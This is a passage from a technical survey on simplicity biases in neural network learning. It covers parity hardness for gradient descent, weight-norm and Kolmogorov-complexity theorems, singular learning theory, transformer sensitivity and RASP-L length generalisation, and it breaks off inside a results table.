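Abbe and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. Apart from some exceptional cases, this condition is also sufficient. In a sequel, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz define a function's leap as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD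 needs about d^(L−1) steps for a leap of L, or about d steps if L is 1, and they prove a version of this for certain functions of continuous inputs and a modified form of SGD. In one experiment with 100 input bits, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in four drops separated by long plateaus, as the network learned the terms from shortest to longest.

### Choosing the lowest degree that fits

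A preference for low degree also affects what a network does on inputs unlike its training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give the example of a majority vote in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no during training. On that data the majority function is identical to

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 2. When voters 1 and 2 do both vote no and voter 3 votes yes, this formula gives +1, so it declares a yes majority with one vote out of three.

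The paper calls such a function a minimum-degree interpolator. It fits all the training data and puts as little weight as possible on the largest products, then on the next largest, and so on. Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this function in some simple models, including two-layer linear networks and networks that train only their last layer. In experiments, transformers that read the whole input at once also tended towards it when the target depended on few bits. But networks trained with very large learning rates, and some other architectures, put more weight on high-degree terms.

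A function of lower degree does not always have a shorter program. Suppose the target is the product of all the bits, but the first bit is always +1 in training. This kind of learner then learns the product of all the bits except the first. A program that multiplies every bit it reads is at least as short and would be right on every input, but the function it computes has a degree one higher.

### Parity: easy to describe, hard for gradient descent

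Parity itself shows the largest mismatch between program length and learnability. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on perceptrons made parity a central example of what was difficult for neural networks, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) says the book contributed to scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s.

Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 50 input bits, with inputs drawn uniformly at random and no wrong labels. Naming the subset takes 50 bits, one for each input position. By the Occam bound, a learner that picks any subset whose parity fits about 3,900 examples will have an error below 1%, with 99% confidence.

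Finding the subset is also easy with the right algorithm. If bits are again written as 0 and 1, and s_i is 1 when bit i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, each example gives an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, the examples 001 → 1, 011 → 0 and 110 → 1 give s₃ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ = 1. So s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, and the target is the parity of the last two bits. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

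A small network can express the solution too. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that a parity of k bits needs only k + 1 hidden ReLU units. Yet experiments have repeatedly found that standard gradient training fails once the subset is even moderately large. (Transformers have difficulties of their own with parity on long inputs.)

### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

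With squared error, the labels affect the gradient for a weight only through the average of y·g, where y is the label and g is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. If y is the parity of a subset S, this average is the Fourier coefficient of g for S.

There are 2^50 subsets, and the squares of all the Fourier coefficients of g add up to the average of g². If g never exceeds 1 in size, the sum is at most 1, so the average square is at most 2^(−50). The coefficient for a typical subset is therefore at most about 2^(−25), or one in 33 million. The gradient is nearly the same whichever subset produced the labels, so it carries almost no information about which subset is correct. Estimating a gradient from a batch of B examples also adds random error of about 1/√B, so detecting a signal this small would take around 10^15 examples.

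A nearly correct guess doesn't help either, because two parities whose subsets differ in a single bit agree on exactly half of all inputs, as two unrelated parities do. Linear algebra avoids this problem by using each example as an exact equation, but averaging over examples destroys that information. Training repeatedly on a small fixed set doesn't restore it in a useful form. The gradient can then be large, but the network can reduce it by memorising the examples, as it does with random labels.

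Training can fail this way even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped model of parity that has none. A path of decreasing loss leads out of a half-learned state, but it starts out so flat that gradient descent has very little slope to follow.

Small subsets are much easier. There are only 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, compared with about 126 trillion ways to choose 25. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that standard networks learn parities of k out of n bits in a number of steps that grows roughly like a power of n, with the exponent proportional to k. The loss hardly changes for most of that time and then drops abruptly, although the weights on the right bits grow slowly throughout.

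### What is proved and what is conjectured

The argument about averages applies to every statistical-query learner. Such a learner asks for the average of some quantity over all examples and receives an answer with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. Michael Kearns, who introduced the model, proved that these learners need exponentially many queries to learn some parities. For n bits, the number is of order 2^n τ², which is about a billion when n = 50 and τ = 0.001. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that bounds of this type therefore apply unconditionally to gradient descent with approximate gradients.

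Shoshani and Shamir note that the statistical-query bound allows an adversary to choose the errors, whereas the errors in ordinary SGD are random. The bound also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so it doesn't show that a particular one, such as the parity of all the input bits, is hard to learn. They proved a result for the parity of any fixed subset of the bits, with random noise added to each gradient step. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and standard random starting weights makes almost no progress unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the width, is exponential in the size of the subset. This proof is unconditional too, but it covers one type of network and a simplified loss. Its constants are so large that, with starting weights of standard deviation 1, it requires subsets of more than 1,000 bits, so the failures at 50 bits remain an experimental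 finding.

Researchers have designed artificial architectures and starting weights that make SGD carry out Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, and so learn any parity. No theorem could therefore show that SGD fails to learn parities on every network. The construction requires very accurate gradients.

Ran Raz proved another unconditional result, which covers all algorithms. As *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) summarises it, a parity learner needs exponentially many examples if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of input bits. This is no obstacle for most networks, because the square for a 50-bit input is only 2,500, and even a small network's weights take up far more bits than that.

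Other hardness results do rest on conjectures. If a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong, simple linear algebra no longer works, and the best known algorithm takes only slightly less than exponential time, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. A related assumption, learning with errors (LWE), concerns equations with small errors in arithmetic modulo a larger number. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) uses it to argue that no efficient algorithm of any kind learns certain classes of simple functions. Such conjectures can be false. In October 2026 an AI-written proof refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other hardness results depended. The statistical-query bound, Shoshani and Shamir's theorem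 and Raz's theorem need no such assumption.

### A short program is not enough

Whether gradient descent learns a parity depends partly on how the inputs are distributed, even though the program stays the same. Suppose the target is the parity of 25 out of 50 bits, and each bit is +1 in 95% of examples instead of half. The average of the label times an input bit is then 0.080 for bits in the subset and 0.065 for the others. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to detect that difference, whereas with uniform inputs both averages are zero. *The merged-staircase property*, by Abbe and colleagues, mentions earlier work in which similar changes to the input distribution allowed networks to learn parities.

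Changing the target can matter even more, and the target that is easier to learn may have the longer description. Specifying the parity of 10 out of 1,000 bits takes about 78 bits, which name the subset. A ten-step staircase on the same inputs takes about 100 bits, because we also have to give the order in which the bits appear. If the leap conjecture holds, SGD takes on the order of 1,000 steps to learn the staircase and 10^27 to learn the parity.

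## Small weights, degenerate weights and program length

Gradient descent can't reduce program length directly, because program length is uncomputable and changes only in whole bits. But it can reduce the size of the weights, for example through weight decay. Weight decay hardly mattered in the random-label experiments, but in other experiments it made networks generalise long after they had memorised their training data. This may be because networks with small weights compute functions with short programs.

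*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proved a link of this kind for looped transformers. A looped transformer repeatedly applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, until one of its units signals it to stop. Its working memory grows by one position with each pass, so it can run any program. In Musat's version, every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies below a fixed maximum size.

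To measure the weights, add up their squares, which is the quantity that weight decay reduces, and divide by δ². Call the result W. Among all looped transformers that compute a function f, the smallest possible W satisfies

W_min(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The theorem also holds for other powers of the weights, such as the sum of their absolute sizes divided by δ. The proof has to show that a network with a small W has a short program, and that a short program fits into a network with a small W.

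### From weights to a program and back

Every non-zero weight has size at least δ and so adds at least 1 to W. A network therefore has at most W non-zero weights. Suppose it has m. Units that receive only zero weights do nothing, so we can delete them, which leaves at most about m units. The weights then fit into a few matrices with at most about m rows and m columns.

We can describe the network by listing the number of non-zero weights in each row, followed by the column and value of each weight. The row counts take a number of bits proportional to m, each column takes log₂ m bits, and the values together take a number proportional to W. The list is therefore at most about W log₂ W bits long, plus smaller terms. A simulator of fixed length turns the list into a program for f, so K(f) can't be much larger than W log₂ W. When K(f) is very large, W must therefore be at least about K(f)/log₂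 K(f).

For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zeros. A weight with only a few possible values can store only a few bits in its value, but many more in its position. An 8 by 8 matrix with three non-zero entries, all equal to δ, has 41,664 possible patterns, enough to store 15 bits, or 5 per non-zero entry. In a larger, sparser matrix, each non-zero entry stores more.

The network reads the matrix one entry at a time, using one counter for the row and one for the column:

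1. The column counter selects a column, whose entries are all 0 or δ.
2. The network adds δ to the entry in the current row and subtracts δ from every entry in the column.
3. The entry in the current row is back at its original value, and all the others are at zero or below, so a ReLU removes them.
4. The counters move on to the next entry.

The counters need weights in proportion to the matrix's side length, which Musat chooses so that they are few compared with the non-zero entries. The rest of the network simulates a general-purpose computer that runs the stored program on the input. This part is the same size for every program, so its share of W shrinks towards zero as programs get longer. The loop keeps W small, much as Chatterjee and Sudijono's code stays short by writing a repeated block only once.

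### A program of a million bits

For K(f) = 1,000,000 bits, log₂ K(f) is 19.9, so the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, each of which would carry about 20 bits.

A million bits is far from the limit in which the formula becomes exact. At this size, Musat's recipe uses a matrix with 2,518 rows and columns and about 375,000 non-zero entries, more than seven times as many as the formula gives. The recipe comes within a factor of two of the formula only when programs reach about 13 trillion bits. A better choice of matrix would come that close for shorter programs, but we can conclude little from the theorem about programs of ordinary length.

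The theorem bounds only a ratio, so it is also weaker than the guarantee that K(f) varies by at most a constant between programming languages. A 1% discrepancy in a million-bit program is 10,000 bits, which would change the function's probability under the 2^(-K) prior by a factor of 2^10,000.

Musat also derives an Occam bound from the list of non-zero weights. If a network with W non-zero weights fits all n training examples, its error rate is at most about W log₂ W/n, plus smaller terms that include an uncomputed constant. For W = 50,000 the main term is 780,000/n, which falls to 10% at 7.8 million examples. The total number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so a large network gets the same guarantee as a small one with the same number of non-zero weights.

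### What small norms leave open

Suppose training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on W. Musat shows that with the right penalty, the network that minimises this sum compresses the training data almost as well as the best program would, in the limit of very complex tasks. The right penalty per unit of W is about the number of bits each weight carries, which is 20 in the example. This penalty depends on the complexity of the best solution, which nobody knows in advance.

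This result, like the main theorem, concerns the global minimum, the best possible weight setting. It doesn't show that gradient descent gets close to that minimum. The parity experiments illustrate that gradient descent can miss a small, correct solution.

The theorem also needs a smallest non-zero weight size, δ. If δ is 1/256, a weight of 1 adds 65,536 to W, as much as 65,536 weights of the smallest size. W is therefore close to the number of non-zero weights only when nearly all of them are the smallest size, as in Musat's construction. Ordinary trained networks have weights of many sizes. Most also lack the loop, although Musat expects similar results for other looped designs that can run any program.

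A theorem about the smallest weights doesn't carry over to random weights either. Random weights that favour small values don't reproduce Solomonoff's prior over programs in the case Musat considered, where networks grow ever larger and their weights are independent draws from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite as the network grows, those weights are so sparse that almost no network ever produces any output. If the expected number grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero.

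Musat calls this negative result partial. Random networks with many non-zero weights might still compute simple functions often, as random non-looped networks did in the measurements on 7-bit functions. But looped transformers can't have a prior that falls exponentially with W. Roughly W^W functions have smallest norm W, and this number grows faster than any exponential in W, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

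### Circuit size and residual networks

Circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function, is the natural counterpart of program length for networks without a loop. A program can use a loop to repeat a step a million times, but a circuit needs new gates for every repetition. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to the weights of networks with residual connections.

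A circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, so Jacot looks at how the number of gates grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If it grows like ε^(-γ), halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. For γ = 2 the factor is 4, and halving the error of an average estimated by random sampling (the Monte Carlo method) also takes 4 times as many samples. Jacot therefore calls functions with γ above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo". Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on how slowly their error falls with more data.

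In this regime, the average of many functions is about as easy to compute as the functions themselves, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on how many there are. To approximate the average, one draws functions at random and computes many of them crudely but only a few precisely. The crude circuits are so much smaller that the few precise ones make up most of the total size. The set of functions with small circuits is therefore nearly convex, meaning that it contains roughly all the averages of its members. Convexity often lets one find a minimum by repeatedly taking small steps that lower the objective. Without it, no known method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute-force search.

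Jacot uses a different measure of the weights from the one behind weight decay. In its simpler form, it adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the output depends on that weight. If the total is R, one can delete all but about R²/ε² of the network's connections without changing the output by more than ε. The rigorous version uses a more complicated measure. A network with a small R therefore has a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot shows how to turn small circuits into a network with a small R, provided the function is smooth enough.

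Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit with up to about a million, ignoring constants. Jacot leaves it to future work to prove that training minimises such a measure. The theorem doesn't cover networks trained with only a general penalty on weight size, such as weight decay, because that penalty doesn't depend on how much a weight affects the output.

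### A correct network that weight penalties reject

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a correct network by hand for a small task and checked how the usual training objectives rank it. The task uses strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network is an LSTM with three memory cells, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. One cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, and the string should end when the count returns to zero. The network is correct for strings of any length.

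They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties on large weights and other methods against overfitting. The network with the lowest loss on held-out strings had trained on strings with up to 21 a's. It was right for up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

The table shows the lowest value of each objective that Lan and colleagues found near each network. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, both multiplied here by 0.1. The MDL objective adds the length of the weights in bits to the prediction loss.

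| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The prediction loss doesn't distinguish the two networks, and both penalties are much lower for the wrong one. This is because the LSTM's memory gates never open or shut completely, so the hand-built network needs weights of 127 and more to push them close to those limits and preserve the count.

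The MDL code writes each weight as a fraction, so code length depends more on a weight's precision than on its size. The weight 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.371 takes 41 because it is written as 371/1000. The L2 penalty, by contrast, is more than 100,000 times larger for 127 than for 0.371.

Lan and colleagues also varied the weights of the hand-built network along two random directions and computed the objectives on a grid of 51 by 51 points. With the L1 or L2 penalty, the lowest point on the grid was a different network that did worse on the test strings, whereas the MDL objective was lowest at the hand-built network. The grid covers only two directions in a space of over 100 dimensions. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, a correct network with small weights could exist elsewhere, and so could a wrong one with a shorter description than the hand-built network.

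This shows that on a specific task, a penalty on weight size can rank a wrong network above one that carries out the short program. It doesn't contradict Musat's theorem, which lets the architecture vary and applies in the limit of very long programs. Here the LSTM's size and gates are fixed, and the program for counting a's and b's is tiny.

The MDL objective provides no useful gradient, because the number of bits jumps up and down with tiny changes in the weights. In earlier work, Lan and other colleagues used an evolutionary search instead, and did find networks that were correct for strings of any length.

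### A short solution that training misses

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a description length for transformers that does have a gradient. They replace each weight with a probability distribution over values, which takes few bits to describe if it is close to a distribution shared by a group of weights. The shared distribution can have several narrow peaks, so the networks with the shortest descriptions reuse a few values many times. A weight whose value doesn't matter can keep the shared distribution and add no bits.

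They proved that, as the transformer's permitted depth and context grow, minimising this description length together with the prediction loss compresses any dataset as well as the best program does, up to an additive constant that doesn't depend on the data. To show this, they constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) and keeps the program in extra tokens placed before the input. An additive constant is a stronger guarantee than Musat's ratio, but it applies to a different and more elaborate objective.

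They tested the objective on parity, comparing networks trained from random weights with a correct solution produced by a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. In the last column, the sequences are longer than those in the training data, and guessing scores about 50%.

| Starting weights | Objective | Weights in bits | Training accuracy | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss alone | – | 100% | 56.4% |
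| Random | With description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | With description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranks the correct solution far above the one that training found, whose description is more than 3,000 times as long. Training therefore failed because of the search, and a better optimiser would have helped. For Lan and colleagues' LSTM, by contrast, even a perfect optimiser with an L2 penalty would have moved away from the hand-built network.

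Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. The shared distribution had several narrow peaks in the hand-built solution, but it collapsed into a single broad peak when the network was trained from random weights. With a broad peak, precise weights need a longer description. They suggest using optimisation methods that prevent this collapse, or defining description length differently.

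### Directions that don't matter

A weight whose value doesn't matter takes no bits to record. Large networks have many such weights, and many combinations of weights that can change together without affecting the function. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how freely the weights can vary around a particular solution.

The weight settings near the solution with average loss within t of the minimum form a region. As t shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to t^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and it is smaller when the volume shrinks more slowly.

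Suppose there are three weights, measured from the solution, and the loss rises like w₁² + w₂⁴ and doesn't depend on w₃. To keep the loss within t, w₁ has to stay within about t^(1/2) and w₂ within about t^(1/4), while w₃ is free. The volume of the region where the loss is within t is then proportional to t^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. If the loss rose quadratically in all three directions, λ would be 3/2. With d weights it would be d/2, the highest value λ can take, and flatter directions reduce it.

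The coefficient matters to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior over weights and updates it on the data. With n examples, the learner can detect differences in average loss of about 1/n, so the region that remains plausible has a volume of about n^(−λ). The probability of the neighbourhood of a solution is then proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n

and L is the average training loss at the solution. The first term penalises a bad fit and the second penalises solutions that need precise weights. If two solutions fit equally well but have coefficients of 5 and 8, then with 1,000 examples the neighbourhood of the first is about 1,000³, or a billion, times as probable.

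An MDL learner uses a fixed number of bits to encode a program, while this penalty grows with the amount of data because a larger dataset determines the weights more precisely.

### Programs with unreliable codes

Connecting λ with program length requires a space in which programs have neighbours. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, built such a space from Turing machines. A Turing machine follows a table that specifies, for each internal state and each symbol it can read, what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. A universal machine can simulate any other machine by looking up entries in that machine's table. Clift and colleagues replaced each entry with a probability distribution, and the universal machine draws a fresh sample every time it looks up the entry. An ordinary machine is the special case in which every entry is certain.

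They proved that a short program has a small coefficient. If the table has room for N symbols and M states, and some correct machine uses only N′ symbols and M′ states, then

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) M′N′.

A table for 10 symbols and 10 states has 2,000 adjustable numbers, so λ could be as high as 1,000. If three symbols and two states are enough for the task, λ is at most 60, because the machine never looks up the other entries and they are free to vary.

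Clift and colleagues tested a machine that accepts a string of A's and B's if it contains at least one A. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, its table has 30 adjustable numbers, and the bound is no better than the maximum, 15. They estimated λ by sampling and got values between 3.2 and 8.1, depending on the length of the strings and the sampling temperature. The estimates are rough, with standard deviations of 1 to 3.5, but well below 15. λ therefore depends on how a program uses its rules as well as how many it has.

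The inequality goes in one direction only. A short program guarantees a small λ, but a small λ doesn't guarantee a short program.

### When a wrong machine wins

The formula for F also shows why a Bayesian learner can prefer an incorrect machine. Suppose a correct machine has λ = 20, while a simpler one has λ = 5 but an average loss 0.01 higher. The table gives F for each, leaving out the loss they share.

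| Examples | Correct machine | Simpler, wrong machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 45 |
| 14,400 | 191 | 192 |
| 100,000 | 230 | 1,058 |

With 1,000 examples, the wrong machine's extra loss adds only 10 to its F, while the correct machine's larger coefficient adds about 104 to its own. The neighbourhood of the wrong machine is then about 10^40 times as probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the coefficient term only in proportion to log n, so the neighbourhood of the correct machine becomes the more probable one after about 14,400 examples. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which may matter when n is small.

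Clift and colleagues compare the switch to a phase transition, such as water freezing. They also hypothesise that regions around simple wrong machines may trap methods that search for programs by gradient descent.

### How the inside of a program affects the coefficient

Two machines can compute the same function by different procedures, and a Bayesian learner of this kind may prefer one of them. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, trace this preference to the effects of the universal machine misreading an entry. For each possible misreading, they count the ways a single occurrence during a run can flip the machine's answer. If a misreading never flips an answer on its own, the loss has no curvature in the corresponding direction. If two misreadings affect the same inputs in the same proportions, the loss also has no curvature along some combination of their two directions.

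For the machine that looks for an A, they worked this out by hand for the six strings of one or two letters, running the machine for two steps. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never flip an answer on their own. For example, writing the wrong symbol after finding an A doesn't change the answer, because the machine has already accepted. Two combinations of the other six directions are also flat, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. One of the four corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in the accepting state while it reads an A. An error in that rule flips the answer for all three strings that begin with A.

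A program's branches also affect the curvature. If a machine handles two kinds of input with separate sets of rules, no input is sensitive to errors in both sets, so the curvature terms linking the two sets are zero.

Machines that can correct errors get a lower limit on λ. If a machine still gives the right answer after any C misreadings, among d permitted types, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

With no error correction, this is the usual maximum, d/2. If a machine can correct any single error, its loss starts with fourth powers instead of squares, so each direction contributes at most 1/4, like w₂ in the earlier example. The 24 harmless misreadings therefore contribute at most 24/4 = 6. This bound applies only when the other entries are free of errors. No machine can correct every type of error, because an error in the final step comes too late to fix.

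A low λ is therefore a sign of robustness to errors, which overlaps with shortness but isn't the same. Unused rules lower λ relative to the size of the table, and redundancy in the rules a machine uses can lower it too. In principle, a longer program with built-in error correction could have a lower λ than a shorter one without it. Murfet and Troiani caution that adding error correction doesn't always help, because the extra rules can go wrong too.

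They suggest that how the loss changes around a solution may also reveal the internal structure of neural networks. But their theorems are about a Bayesian learner and Turing machines, and don't show that gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small λ.

The coefficient λ also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. On that machine, the structure of the skipped part has no effect on the loss. There is a proven limit on how much Kolmogorov complexity can vary with the choice of machine, but nobody has proved one for λ.

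## What counts as simple for a transformer

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and for a function as small as parity, the machine can affect that length more than the function does. An LSTM reads its input one symbol at a time, so it can compute parity by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. A transformer takes in all the symbols at once and passes them through a fixed number of layers, so it can't flip a bit 40 times in a row.

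If only 4 of 40 bits matter, the program gets about 17 bits longer because it has to specify which 4. A machine that reads one bit at a time also has to keep track of its position, which can increase the internal states it needs from 2 to about 80. But the task gets easier for a transformer, because attention can collect information from a few positions wherever they are.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 examples of each task. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the parity depended on only 4 of the bits, transformers generalised well, whereas LSTMs fitted every training example but scored about 50% on new ones. A measure of simplicity that predicts what transformers learn therefore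 has to reflect how transformers compute.

### Sensitivity

One candidate is sensitivity, the average number of bits whose flipping, one at a time, changes the output. For three bits:

| Inputs | Flips that change the majority | Flips that change the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 0 | 3 |
| 001, 010, 100, 011, 101, 110 | 2 | 3 |
| Average over all eight | 1.5 | 3 |

The gap between majority and parity widens as the input gets longer. On 101 bits, majority has a sensitivity of about 8, because one flip changes the result only when the vote is nearly tied, while parity has a sensitivity of 101. A table filled in by coin tosses has a sensitivity of about half the number of bits, and copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at any length. Sensitivity is closely related to degree, because it equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its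 product. Majority on three bits has four coefficients of size 1/2, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

Bhattamishra and colleagues first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks on strings of 20 bits. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, but far fewer LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers' was somewhat lower.

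They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, with labels assigned by coin toss. The labels follow no rule, so whatever a network does on other strings comes from its inductive bias. Both kinds learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but when they had fitted every label, the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

Transformers also handled wrong labels well when the target depended on only a few bits. With 5% to 20% of the training labels flipped, they learned the parity of 4 bits perfectly without fitting the flipped labels, though some began to memorise those labels after much more training. LSTMs memorised the flipped labels and did no better than chance on new strings.

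With 5 relevant bits out of 100, the transformers didn't generalise well either. On film reviews, they did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues don't regard the bias as a direct explanation of the transformers' success on sparse parity, since nobody knows exactly how they found the right bits or why the LSTMs overfitted.

### Why sensitive functions are fragile

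Transformers can represent parity but have trouble learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes this to the shape of the loss around a correct solution.

Attention takes weighted averages over positions. If it spreads its weight over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n, but for parity that flip has to reverse the answer. Layer normalisation can magnify the difference, because it scales up the values in a layer when their spread is tiny. But the spread is tiny only if the model's weights balance almost exactly, and a slight change to them usually upsets the balance and removes most of the sensitivity.

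Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about a transformer that outputs +1 or −1. When its weights change by a small random amount, the average squared change in its output is, for long inputs, at least about s/n minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. Here s is the sensitivity and n is the number of bits. This bound holds however small the weight change is. For parity, s/n is 1, which is as large as the average squared change from replacing every output with 0. For majority, s/n falls towards zero as n grows, so the theorem doesn't predict fragility.

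Researchers trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, then added small random noise to the finished weights. For parity, the damage from the noise rose steadily with input length. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. On 25-bit parity, the transformer became fragile to noise when its training loss fell to zero.

This also helps explain the failure on longer inputs. Even if training gets very close to weights that compute parity at every length, the remaining error in the weights makes the answers wrong once inputs are long enough. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. It also covers transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, while positions in language models can't attend to later ones.

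Average sensitivity can hide how sensitivity varies from input to input. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. For majority on 101 bits, 84% of inputs are like this. Parity and copying the first bit have no such inputs, even though copying has an average sensitivity of only 1. They proved that the weights encoding functions with too few such inputs take up zero volume in the space of weights, so random weights almost surely don't encode one of these functions.

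The theorem therefore rules out copying one bit, which Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned on strings of up to 700 bits. The two results are compatible because the theorem requires one setting of the weights to work at every length, while the experiments fixed the length in advance. Results about unlimited length can thus be a poor guide to the lengths people use. Kövér and colleagues also show that if layer normalisation includes the small stabilising constant that programmers normally add, the only functions a transformer can compute with a fixed margin at every length are constant ones.

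Two other papers from 2026 question how useful low sensitivity is outside such tasks. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* points out that the measure is hard to extend to inputs other than bits, and that in language models every token has some influence on the output, with the first and last tokens having the most. *Trapped by simplicity* argues that when random errors are in the input bits instead of the labels, the bias towards low sensitivity keeps transformers from learning the true function.

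### A programming language made of attention

Sensitivity is defined for functions with a fixed number of input bits, but a program can run on inputs of any length, so length generalisation is a natural test of whether a network has learned something like a program. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021, is a language for writing programs that a transformer can run. Every operation acts on a whole sequence. It either applies a function to each position separately or imitates attention. To imitate attention, it applies a yes/no test from each position to itself and every earlier position, then averages the values at the positions that pass. RASP has no loops or branches.

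In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted RASP to operations they expected transformers to learn easily. In their version, RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move one step forwards or backwards, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to exclude any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, which is the MDL rule with a code suited to the transformer.

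A preference for simple RASP-L programs can predict different results from a preference for low degree. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether 20 bits were all 1, using data in which the last 5 were always 1. The lowest-degree function that fits this data ignores those 5 bits. But the simplest RASP-L program searches the whole input for a 0, which takes one line, and ignoring some positions would take extra code. When the researchers put zeros among the last 5 bits, the transformer got every answer right.

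Whether copying a sequence counts as simple depends on the programming language. In Python, one line copies any sequence. In RASP-L, copying is easy if no token occurs twice, because the program can find the earlier occurrence of the token it just wrote and write the token that followed it. If the sequence consists of only two different tokens, this method no longer finds the right place, and the program would need the kind of arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids.

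### Addition in two directions

Addition fails the condition in its usual format but meets it if the answer is written last digit first. To compute 381 + 619 in the usual format, a transformer must begin with the 1 of 1000, which depends on every digit of both numbers. In reverse order, each step needs only the next digit of each number and the carry. The transformer can work out the carry from the previous step, because there is a carry exactly when the previous two digits add up to more than the digit written for them. For 54 + 37, the first step gives 4 + 7 = 11 and writes 1. Since 11 is more than 1, the next step adds a carry and writes 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

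The transformer still has to find the right pair of digits. Zhou and colleagues put a matching letter in front of each digit, so 54 becomes a5b4. The network can then look for a letter instead of calculating a position. The table shows results on inputs longer than those in training. The two addition rows with letter hints use the hardest cases, where the carry travels as far as possible.

| Task | Short RASP-L program known? | Result on longer inputs |
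|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
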